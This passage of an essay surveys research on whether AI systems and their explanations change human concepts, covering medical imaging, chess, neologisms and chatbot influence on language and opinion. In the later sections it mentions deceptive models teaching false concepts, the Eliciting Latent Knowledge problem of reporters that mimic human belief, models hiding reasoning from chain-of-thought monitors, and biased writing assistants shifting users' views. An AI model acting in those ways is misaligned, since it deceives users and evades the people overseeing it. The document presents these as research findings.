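Medical images allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check answers against facts about the patient. Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph any better than by guessing, but neural networks can. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) lists a network trained on almost 1.8 million images that reached an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given a random image from a man and another from a woman, the network has a 97% chance of rating the man's as more likely to be male.

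Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such a network to look for visible differences that doctors had missed. According to the summary reproduced in Bownds (2023), *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers*, they trained a network to classify sex, studied visualisations of how it did so, wrote down hypotheses, and tested them on other images. The group's conference abstract, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, reports that five of nine hypotheses held up in a final check on new data. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels, more branches, more points where vessels meet, a larger area of vessels in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker region around the optic nerve.

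The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use these features. Before training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. They improved significantly after training, with an effect size of *d* = 2.63, which means the average gain was roughly 2.63 times the typical spread of scores. This is a very large effect, but it doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, because the spread can be small when nearly everyone starts close to 50%. If the spread were 5 percentage points, for example, a rise from 50% to 63% would produce an effect this large.

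The ophthalmologists already had the categories "male" and "female" and knew what retinal vessels were. They learned cues connecting the two, so their cue weights shifted from about zero to something useful. The shift was not necessarily toward the network, because the follow-up tests measured real eyes, and male and female eyes can differ in ways the network doesn't use. The network may mainly have helped people decide where to look, after which they learned something about the world.

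People may not need named features for this kind of learning. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, had people without medical training look for signs of cancer in mammograms. In the main experiment, they saw only the images and received feedback after each answer. They learned to detect the signs at a statistically significant level, and their eye movements changed as they learned. Such people may have new perceptual cues without being able to describe them. The ophthalmologists may therefore have been able to learn a good deal from labelled photographs alone. To find out what explanations add, researchers would have to give two groups the same photographs and feedback, but give the features to only one.

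### A category that pathologists also found

Colon cancer provides a better candidate for a new category. In 2021, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* described a network that predicted patients' survival from microscope slides. To see what the network had learned, the researchers grouped similar parts of the slides into clusters. The cluster with the highest risk score looked distinctive enough for people to recognise, and they called it the tumor adipose feature. Healio (2023) quotes a definition of the feature as moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their normal structure) close to fat cells.

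In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tested whether pathologists could use this feature. The pathologists learned to score it reproducibly, and their scores separated patients with better prospects from those with worse prospects in an independent set of cases. L'Imperio and colleagues call this the first validation of human experts learning from machine learning in pathology.

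This goes further than the retinal study, because the pathologists used a new category to sort slides and draw an inference about survival. They already knew tumour cells and fat cells, but treating the closeness of the two as a feature worth naming and scoring was new.

But pathologists found a similar feature without the network's help. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, also from 2021, describes a pattern they had noticed during routine diagnosis, in which tumour cells at the advancing edge lie in fat tissue without provoking a reaction. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares this pattern with the network's feature and finds that the two arose independently and share "striking similarities".

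This weakens the case as an example of people learning a concept that only a machine had found. It also makes the category more credible, because a network and a group of pathologists arrived at nearly the same one in different ways. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, likewise reports substantial overlap and finds that the human-observed feature predicts worse outcomes. All the studies it includes used data from past patients, so researchers still have to show how well the feature predicts outcomes in new ones.

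*The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* calls the two categories very similar but not identical. In colorectal cancer, a tumour counts as SARIFA-positive if at least five tumour cells directly touch fat cells. The network's feature requires only that tumour cells be close to fat, and its link with outcomes depends on how much of it is present. A slide with tumour cells near the fat but not touching it would not meet the human definition but might still fit the network's cluster. If pathologists who had studied the network's examples classified such slides differently from pathologists who had learned the SARIFA rule, this would be good evidence that the first group had learned the network's category.

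They might not be able to copy that boundary exactly. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* analysed clusters from another network and warns that one cluster can contain several kinds of visual pattern, so no precise definition fits every image in it. A phrase such as "tumour cells close to fat" may describe only most of a cluster. The pathologists would then have learned a simpler human category suggested by the cluster.

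A category can also be useful when people understand very little about it. The 2021 survival study listed several possible reasons why the feature predicts death, including obesity, effects of the fat cells themselves and the shape of the tumour's edge. At that point, a pathologist could infer only that a patient with the feature was at greater risk. Researchers working on SARIFA have since connected it with changes in fat metabolism and the immune system. The category becomes more like a full scientific concept as researchers find more that they can infer from it.

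### Candidates that scientists have yet to adopt

Eye researchers are also looking for new categories, but the results so far are more modest. *Deep learning–based clustering of OCT images* used retinal scans from 3,456 adults to propose new markers of age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Its network learned to represent the scans without human labels, so existing diagnoses didn't determine how it grouped them. A proposed marker is only a cluster until specialists can recognise it and show that it is informative about the disease.

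*The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that flag unusual features in retinal images. These programs can find established markers without being told about them, especially ones with strong contrast and clear edges. Wittmann and colleagues describe discovering new markers mainly as a future possibility. In the two-circle picture, such methods have so far mostly found concepts in the overlap, which people and machines share.

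The 2025 study of diabetic eye disease used its sex classifier to look for differences in how the disease appears in men and women. Any such differences could be more useful to doctors than sex itself, which they can look up in the patient's record. But like the retinal features, they would begin as new cues within categories that doctors already use.

### Predicting the concept on new cases

The grandmasters learned from fixed lines of play and could not ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest that future participants could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, as Go players already do with KataGo. Kim and colleagues go further and propose that the model should teach users through a conversation that adapts to them. They call this agentic interpretability.

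One proposal builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but achievable with guidance. The example is an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk and has a concept called super_chess_37. It could design puzzles at the right level for a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and answer the player's questions about them. The proposal includes no experiment, so it provides no evidence yet that conversation teaches such concepts better than examples do.

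Learning concepts by talking with the model also has a serious difficulty, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Models often can't explain why they behave as they do, just as fluent native speakers may be unable to state the grammar of their language. A model could therefore teach a clear, well-adapted concept that plays no part in its own decisions. A deceptive model could teach such a concept on purpose, which matters if people want to learn its concepts in order to check it. Researchers could look for contradictions by altering the model's activations during the conversation and asking it to explain what changed. When the stakes are high, Kim and colleagues still prefer methods that inspect the network directly.

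Their test of understanding avoids relying on the model's explanation. They treat a concept as a function *f* that takes an input *x*, and perhaps the model's output *y*, and returns the right answer *c*:

*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

The function might return whether the model would refuse a request, whether it would rate an answer as good, or whether a certain neuron fires. After the lesson, a person predicts *c* for new cases, and the researchers compare these predictions with what the model does. If they can't compute *f*, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring performance instead, for example whether a chess player's rating rises.

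The new cases need careful selection. If a concept is present in only 20% of positions, someone who always answers "no" will be right 80% of the time. People can also pass by learning a shortcut. Suppose a model tends to rate flowery answers highly because it responds to something that usually comes with flowery language. Someone who learns to look for flowery language will do well until the test includes plain answers that the model rates highly or flowery ones that it doesn't.

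Schut's team could have run such a test, since its vectors and AlphaZero's search can be used to label new positions. Researchers could show players a mix of examples and non-examples before and after the lesson and ask which ones share the concept. Getting better at this would be much better evidence that players had learned a new category than finding more of AlphaZero's moves, particularly if they could still do it a month later.

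Even then, the players might understand the concept without adopting it. To distinguish the two, researchers could ask players which move AlphaZero would choose in each position and which move they would choose themselves. The grandmasters who wrote down AlphaZero's move and then played another in effect gave different answers to those two questions.

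## Do explanations carry the model's concepts, or translate them into ours?

People can only follow an explanation whose terms they understand, which may prevent explanations from teaching them new concepts. If a researcher describes something inside a network as "positive sentiment", readers understand because they already have that concept. The description may be inaccurate, and the readers' own concepts don't change. On this view, explanations in words can hardly change people's concepts, because putting the model's concepts into familiar terms loses whatever is unfamiliar. The grandmasters in Schut's study avoided this problem by studying moves without words, but most explanations of AI rely on words.

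This objection goes too far, since Bauer's investors gave familiar traits new weights after seeing explanations. The explanations used human names for the traits, with numbers beside them that described the model. Translation can therefore convey cue weights, but whether it can convey a category that people don't have is less clear.

### How labels and probes bring in human concepts

Researchers who find a feature in a network usually look at the inputs that activate it most and give it a short label. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017. It correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, but the label encourages people to assume that the neuron matches the human concept of sentiment.

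Suppose a feature responds to 1,000 passages, of which 800 express positive sentiment and 200 are polite refusals. The label "positive sentiment" is right for 80% of the passages. But it omits the refusals, where the feature differs from the human concept, so a reader who sees only the label misses the only part that could have taught them something new.

Probes are similarly limited, because they test only for the properties their designers chose. If researchers had probed the Othello network only for black and white squares, they might have concluded that it had a blurred version of the human concept, and missed its division of the squares into "mine" and "yours".

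Sparse autoencoders search for a network's features without human labels, but they still depend on a theory of what features are. They rewrite the network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, this assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. If a network stores something differently, as language models do when they arrange the weekdays in a circle, the method may break it into pieces that fit the theory, and a person then has to interpret those pieces.

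Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that nobody can fully remove the interpreter's concepts from an explanation. They still think explanations are worth pursuing, because the aim is to make a model understandable to people, and what people can understand depends on what they already know.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine concepts. A new label such as "sentiment-M" would at least remind researchers that the model's concept probably differs from theirs. A good word also has a useful level of detail. A list of every activation is too specific to reuse, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general to help much in predicting its moves.

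They consider the reply that ordinary language can already describe any concept, even if the description is long. They accept that this may be true but argue that long descriptions are hard to combine. For example, English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" because they have the word "house". The tumour feature that pathologists learned partly supports both sides, since its definition uses only familiar terms, but a short name made it easier to score and discuss.

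Their method teaches a new word to a language model. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers add a word *w* with its own embedding and freeze the rest of the model. They then write instructions containing the word, such as "Give me a *w* answer", and pair each with one response that has the intended quality and one that lacks it. Training looks for the embedding *E* that solves this problem:

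minimise the average of *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)

Here *x* is the instruction, *y*⁺ is the response with the quality, and *y*⁻ is the one without it. The loss *L* falls as the model becomes more likely to produce *y*⁺ rather than *y*⁻. Only *E* changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In one early test, the language model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It almost always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. A new word for "diverse", which communicated a human concept to the model, greatly increased that chance.

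In a test that went in the opposite direction, the researchers had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense, Gemma gave a recipe. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused on safety grounds. On average, Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. A person could learn from such examples that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, though the gap is modest.

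Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven qualities, including brevity, flattery and being wrong. They measured success as follows:

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word with the model's description to see if the effect was the same. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap. The best one-word synonyms closed only 39%. One of the new words made the model use "like" very often and closed 103% of the gap, but its long description closed only 32%. A word can therefore work well for a model even if the model describes it poorly.

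Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word for one-sentence answers, and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Explanations in plain English may therefore mislead, because a model may respond to a familiar word in a way that no English speaker would expect. But once the researchers had found the unexpected meaning, they could describe it in ordinary English.

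These experiments provide little evidence about concept shift in people, because nobody tested whether a person could learn the words. Most of the concepts were also ones people already have. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality with no obvious human name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given a few examples instead. A model can evidently pick up this concept from a single new word, but the word could be meaningless to a human reader.

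### When a hidden concept makes known ones conflict

Instead of naming a machine concept, researchers can look for signs that the human set is missing one. The flatworlder who didn't know about depth had such a sign when a diver got closer to both poles at once. Parisini and colleagues call this kind of contradiction concept frustration and define it geometrically. Take two known concepts, *a* and *b*, and an unlabelled direction *d* from the network. The three are frustrated if

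sign of sim(*a*, *b*) ≠ sign of [sim(*a*, *d*) × sim(*b*, *d*)].

Here sim is a similarity between −1 and 1. For the flatworlder, the distances to the two poles are negatively related, so the direct comparison implies that they move in opposite directions. Depth is negatively related to each distance, and the product of two negatives is positive, so the comparison through depth implies that the distances move together.

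The usual measure of similarity is the angle between two directions, but this gives equal importance to parts of the network that don't affect the task. Parisini and colleagues instead weight the directions by a matrix:

*F* = average of *p*(1 − *p*) *gg*ᵀ

In this formula, *p* is the model's probability of answering yes, and *g* is the direction in which a small change in the activations would alter the answer most. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The average includes only cases near the decision boundary. Two concepts are therefore similar if they push close decisions the same way.

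One of their examples is detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines with a concept bottleneck model, which scores a set of named concepts and then bases its answer on those scores. The first version's only concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other. It lacked sentiment intensity, which rises with both. When the researchers added intensity, the frustration between the first two concepts fell. They found the same pattern in a task of telling gulls from terns. The ordinary measure of similarity showed no difference in either task.

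The evidence is thin. The *p*-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from ten data splits with overlapping training sets. The researchers also knew which concept was missing because they had left it out, and people already have the concept of strong feeling. The method may help find concepts that only machines have, but these experiments don't show that it can. They show that a model's concepts reorganise after it gains a new category, but they don't show whether a person's would do the same.

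### Do capable minds end up with the same concepts?

The opposing view is that people and machines will end up with much the same concepts anyway, because both learn from the same world. The researcher John Wentworth calls one version the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its behaviour from outside requires little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth proposes that many parts of the world have such summaries, and that a wide range of minds would find them useful.

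In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If human concepts were also close to that common model, explanations would have little to reshape. They would mainly match human words to concepts that people and the networks already shared.

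A network and a group of pathologists separately discovered the same tumour feature, which fits this view. But Hewitt and colleagues doubt that human and machine concepts will converge by themselves. They may have seemed to converge while machines were catching up with people, but machines that surpass people may develop concepts that people don't have. This is a prediction, so measurements of existing models can't settle it.

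Huh's team compared vision models, which processed pictures, with language models, which processed the pictures' captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption with the language model. The score was the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common. More capable language models scored higher.

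In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size distorts many such comparisons. Wider networks can look more similar by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The team shuffled the pictures and captions to estimate the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

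Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so two models could match one car with another because there were few cars in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs, and the share of matching neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a larger set, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35–62% of neighbours in the larger sets. The paper also found that agreement with vision models had stopped rising among recent language models, even as their scores on reasoning tests improved.

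Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a huge collection than in a small one, which explains at least part of the fall. Shi and colleagues also show that Gröger's correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the choice of layers, so they consider convergence of the overall arrangement an open question. The first point mostly confirms that the larger test was stricter. It doesn't show that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions, and models of the same kind passed the stricter test much more often.

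*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures don't show that two models represent the same thing. A family tree and a river system, for instance, can have the same pattern of branches.

### Comparing models with people

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared models with people on abstract words such as "justice". In earlier psychological experiments, people had listed whatever properties or situations these words brought to mind. The researchers gave the same task to 21 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

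The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: physical experience, emotions and other internal states, social situations, and associations with other words. They then checked whether people and models gave each kind of answer for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models relied more on word associations and mentioned emotions less than people did. They resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models weren't reliably more human-like.

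The models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate how strongly a word related to a given dimension, such as emotion or colour. The best correlation was 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models scored higher. So models can recover much of the human pattern when asked about it directly, but they don't produce it spontaneously. In terms of concept shift, they seem to have many of the same cues as people but weight them differently.

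Evidence from everyday objects is more favourable to convergence. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more like a third. They built a map of 128 objects from each model's 35,000 choices and compared it with a map based on human choices. Larger models tended to have more human-like maps, but size made no significant difference once they accounted for other model features. GPT-5.4, which they tested for comparison, had a less human-like map than some open models that scored much lower on ordinary benchmarks.

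The strongest predictor of similarity was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Some of the similarity may come from people shaping the model rather than from the model independently learning the same natural categories. Instruction tuning may have had the opposite effect in Chlapanis's study, where models without it were moderately closer to people, but that comparison required different prompts.

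These results suggest that people and models share many broad categories, especially for concrete things, but differ in finer distinctions and in what they associate with abstract words. People therefore have less room to acquire wholly new everyday categories than to change where they draw the boundaries of existing ones and how much weight they give each cue. There may be more room for new categories in specialised fields such as Go or pathology, where models can learn from patterns that people have never examined.

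### Translating what a model knows

Even a model with unfamiliar concepts may have information about things people care about. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show, so its network presumably keeps track of what happens to the diamond, though perhaps in terms with no simple equivalent of "diamond". The problem of matching a model's categories to human ones is called ontology identification.

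The owners could train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the network's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" It might learn to translate what the network represents. Alternatively, it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters behave as follows:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Answer by translation | Answer by predicting human belief |
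|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training on the first two cases can't distinguish the reporters because both give the right answers. In the third case, if the people who label the training data are fooled too, they will mark the correct translation as a mistake. Training could therefore favour the reporter that predicts human belief. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the network may have something close to the concept of a diamond, which would make translation easier to learn but wouldn't guarantee that the reporter learns it.

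A reporter that predicts human beliefs would repeat people's own conclusions to them. Their concepts wouldn't move toward the model's, but people might become more confident in the concepts they already had because an AI seemed to agree. The same could happen with written explanations if training rewards a model for explanations that people find convincing, because people tend to be convinced by explanations that fit what they already think.

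### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

An explanation can also describe a process that the model didn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. Suppose a model adds 6 and 8 by combining remainders, but its explanation describes starting at 8 and counting up six. Counting up always gives the right sum, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful, but a reader learns nothing from it about the model's method.

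Written reasoning may also be becoming a less complete guide to what models do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Readers can't assume that written reasoning includes every step that mattered, though neither finding means that it is usually false.

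People who learn from unfaithful explanations may still change their concepts lastingly, but toward the stated reasons rather than toward the model's concepts. Suppose a credit model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode, while its written explanations mention only swings in the bank balance. A loan officer who reads hundreds of them may start to give balance swings more weight. She won't necessarily pick up the model's bias against certain postcodes, and she may refuse sound firms with irregular income that the model would accept. If researchers compared her errors only with the model's, they might conclude that the explanations hadn't changed her concepts. They would also have to compare her errors with those of someone who followed the stated reasons.

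## Does working with language models change people's words and categories?

When people talk about something unfamiliar, they often settle on a shared name for it and a shared way of seeing it. Two people looking at an odd arrangement of triangles might begin with "someone jumping, with one arm in the air" and a few minutes later just say "the dancer". The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact in 1996. Conversations with language models could change people's concepts in the same way, and they are now common. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

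### What changes when people talk to each other

A pact might be no more than a label for one object, like a person's name. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether it reaches further. They recruited 163 pairs of people, of which they kept 151 for analysis, and showed them tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. The experiment had three stages:

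- Each person described 20 tangrams alone.
- The pair played a game with ten other tangrams. One person described a tangram by chat, and the other had to pick it out of the ten. Five of the tangrams came up in all five rounds of the game, and the other five came up only once.
- The partners took turns describing the first 20 tangrams again, this time for each other, so each person described ten of them.

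Every tangram in the game resembled two of the original 20. The partners' descriptions of shapes they had never discussed became more alike, by about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. The more a new shape looked like one from the game, the more a person's description of it resembled the description from the game. We would expect this if the partners had learned something like a category, which people extend to similar cases, but not if a pact to call one shape "the dancer" were only a label.

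The effect is small, and some of it may have arisen because people in the last stage were writing for a partner, which could make anyone's descriptions more conventional. Ji and colleagues put the probability that repeated discussion increased the effect at 94%, so that comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. They also measured how people described the shapes and did not ask anyone to sort them. Still, the study gives a useful standard for showing that conversation has changed people's concepts, which is that the change should extend to things the partners never talked about.

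Pacts also tend to be specific to one partner. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which speakers did not necessarily use an agreed name with someone new. So even if a person and a chatbot agree on a name, the person might not use it outside the chat.

### People and GPT-5 in the same game

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a similar game to test whether people form pacts with a language model. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, seeing each shape once every ten rounds and swapping roles after every round. The pairs were two people, a person and GPT-5, or two copies of GPT-5. The researchers kept data from 109 people and did not tell them what kind of partner they had.

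To see whether pairs settled on stable names, the researchers compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same shape:

overlap = number of words in both descriptions / number of words in either

If "the leaping dancer" becomes "leaping dancer", the overlap is 2/3. The results from the start to the end of the game were as follows:

| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Overlap |
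|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure at the end |

The two copies of GPT-5 understood each other poorly at first, so they seem to have built their conventions during the game. They used long geometric descriptions, and only 5% of their messages relied mainly on analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 68% of messages between people. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. GPT-5 reused significantly more of its own words after another copy of itself had understood them, but not after a person had.

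To test whether the mismatch was only a matter of style, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment with 142 people, in which they told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Descriptions in the mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved somewhat (*p* = 0.04). Overlap did not improve significantly, and the mixed pairs still scored well below human pairs on both measures. Yet 59% of the people who played with this version thought their partner was human.

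Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did agree on short names, so the model could form human-like conventions. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret the shapes in similar ways before they start. This fits evidence that people and models share many broad categories but differ in finer distinctions. However, the researchers had adjusted the instructions after watching games between AIs, so the instructions may have suited AI partners better. They also tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting, in 2025, and stronger models may do better. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vaduguru and colleagues in which a model did form conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and brevity.

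The game is indirect evidence about concept shift, because nobody tested how the participants saw the shapes afterwards. It suggests that talking to a model for one session doesn't automatically lead a person to adopt its concepts. The participants also had little success in getting the model to adopt theirs.

People usually repair such mismatches by asking what the other person means. Subramonyam and colleagues want software to support the same kind of repair during a task. In their poster example, the system could show that it interprets "appealing for a five-year-old" in terms of colour, lettering and pictures. The user could add that the amount of text matters too, or tell the system to use a children's museum as its reference instead of a birthday party. The team based the framework on existing research and their own design discussions, without an experiment on users, and they do not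 assume that the displayed interpretation matches the model's internal state. Such a display might help users keep their own priorities, but it might also speed up concept shift if users decide that the system's list is better than theirs.

### Words that pass from chatbots into speech

People pick up a chatbot's words much more easily. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI. The researchers had secretly told the AI to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud, with no AI present. They used the AI's synonym 58% of the time and the other one 23% of the time. In a final direct choice between the two words,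 they picked the AI's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed the pattern in the AI's vocabulary.

This change lasted at least a few minutes after the conversation and carried over to new pictures. But only people's words changed, because the researchers had chosen pairs of words that fit the same object, and people could switch from "cup" to "mug" without seeing the object differently. This may be why they aligned with the AI here but not in the tangram game, where they had to see a dancer in a group of triangles before they could call it "the dancer".

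Yakura and colleagues also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in 824,634 podcast episodes they had screened for unscripted conversation. Speech is better evidence than writing here, since a word in an essay may have come straight from ChatGPT. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had several GPT models edit human texts and compared the vocabulary before and after. They then estimated how common each favoured word would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix's frequency closely matched the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

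In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, but in sports podcasts it was 7% less common. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose relative to their estimates (13 clearly) and 8 fell (2 clearly).

Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, when the public was learning to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was replacing the free version of its model. By early 2026, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the estimate. Speakers may have avoided the word or encountered it less often. "Boast" and "meticulous" remained more common.

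Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller change when they studied 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. Twenty words that language models overuse became about 23% more common on average, compared with about 3% for a set of synonyms. Fourteen of the twenty became more common, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. One of the five was "align", which people may have used more because they were discussing AI alignment. The mix of speakers also changed, since Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one.

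Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, partly because many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT. Yakura's team partly addressed this by repeating its analysis with false release dates and finding no comparable acceleration in the years before the real release. This result and the experiment make it likely that chatbots contributed to the change in speech.

The evidence from writing is broader but harder to interpret. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news articles from 2020–2021 with articles from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15.1%. Some of the articles may contain AI-written text, so the figures don't show how much journalists' own vocabulary has changed.

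### Borrowed text and borrowed opinions

Writing assistants can affect what people write about as well as which words they use. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking for two weeks' leave. Just over half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

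The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple classifier could identify a writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contain few obvious clues such as dish names, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indian writers moved toward the Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved toward the Indians'. For example, one Indian participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another, with suggestions, wrote mostly about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

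The AI supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts, so the texts could have become more alike without any change in the writers. The study therefore shows that participants relied on the AI, but it doesn't show whether the second writer came to think of Diwali as a generic family holiday, which would be an important concept shift. To find out whether anything lasted, Agarwal and colleagues would have had to ask the same people to write another text without the suggestions.

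Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested people after they had finished writing, but asked about their opinions rather than their words or categories. The 1,506 participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. One group had no assistant, and the other two each had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those without one.

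In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect was small for both assistants (*d* = 0.22 for the favourable one and 0.19 for the critical one). Most users considered the suggestions balanced, and most did not think the assistant had changed their argument. Glickman and Sharot's participants similarly underestimated the influence of a biased algorithm.

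*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found similar effects on other political questions in two later experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when people read them as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias didn't reduce its influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. Perhaps suggestions can shift opinions just by interrupting people while they are deciding what they think. Jakesch's team had raised this possibility, along with the idea that people infer their opinions from what they have just written.

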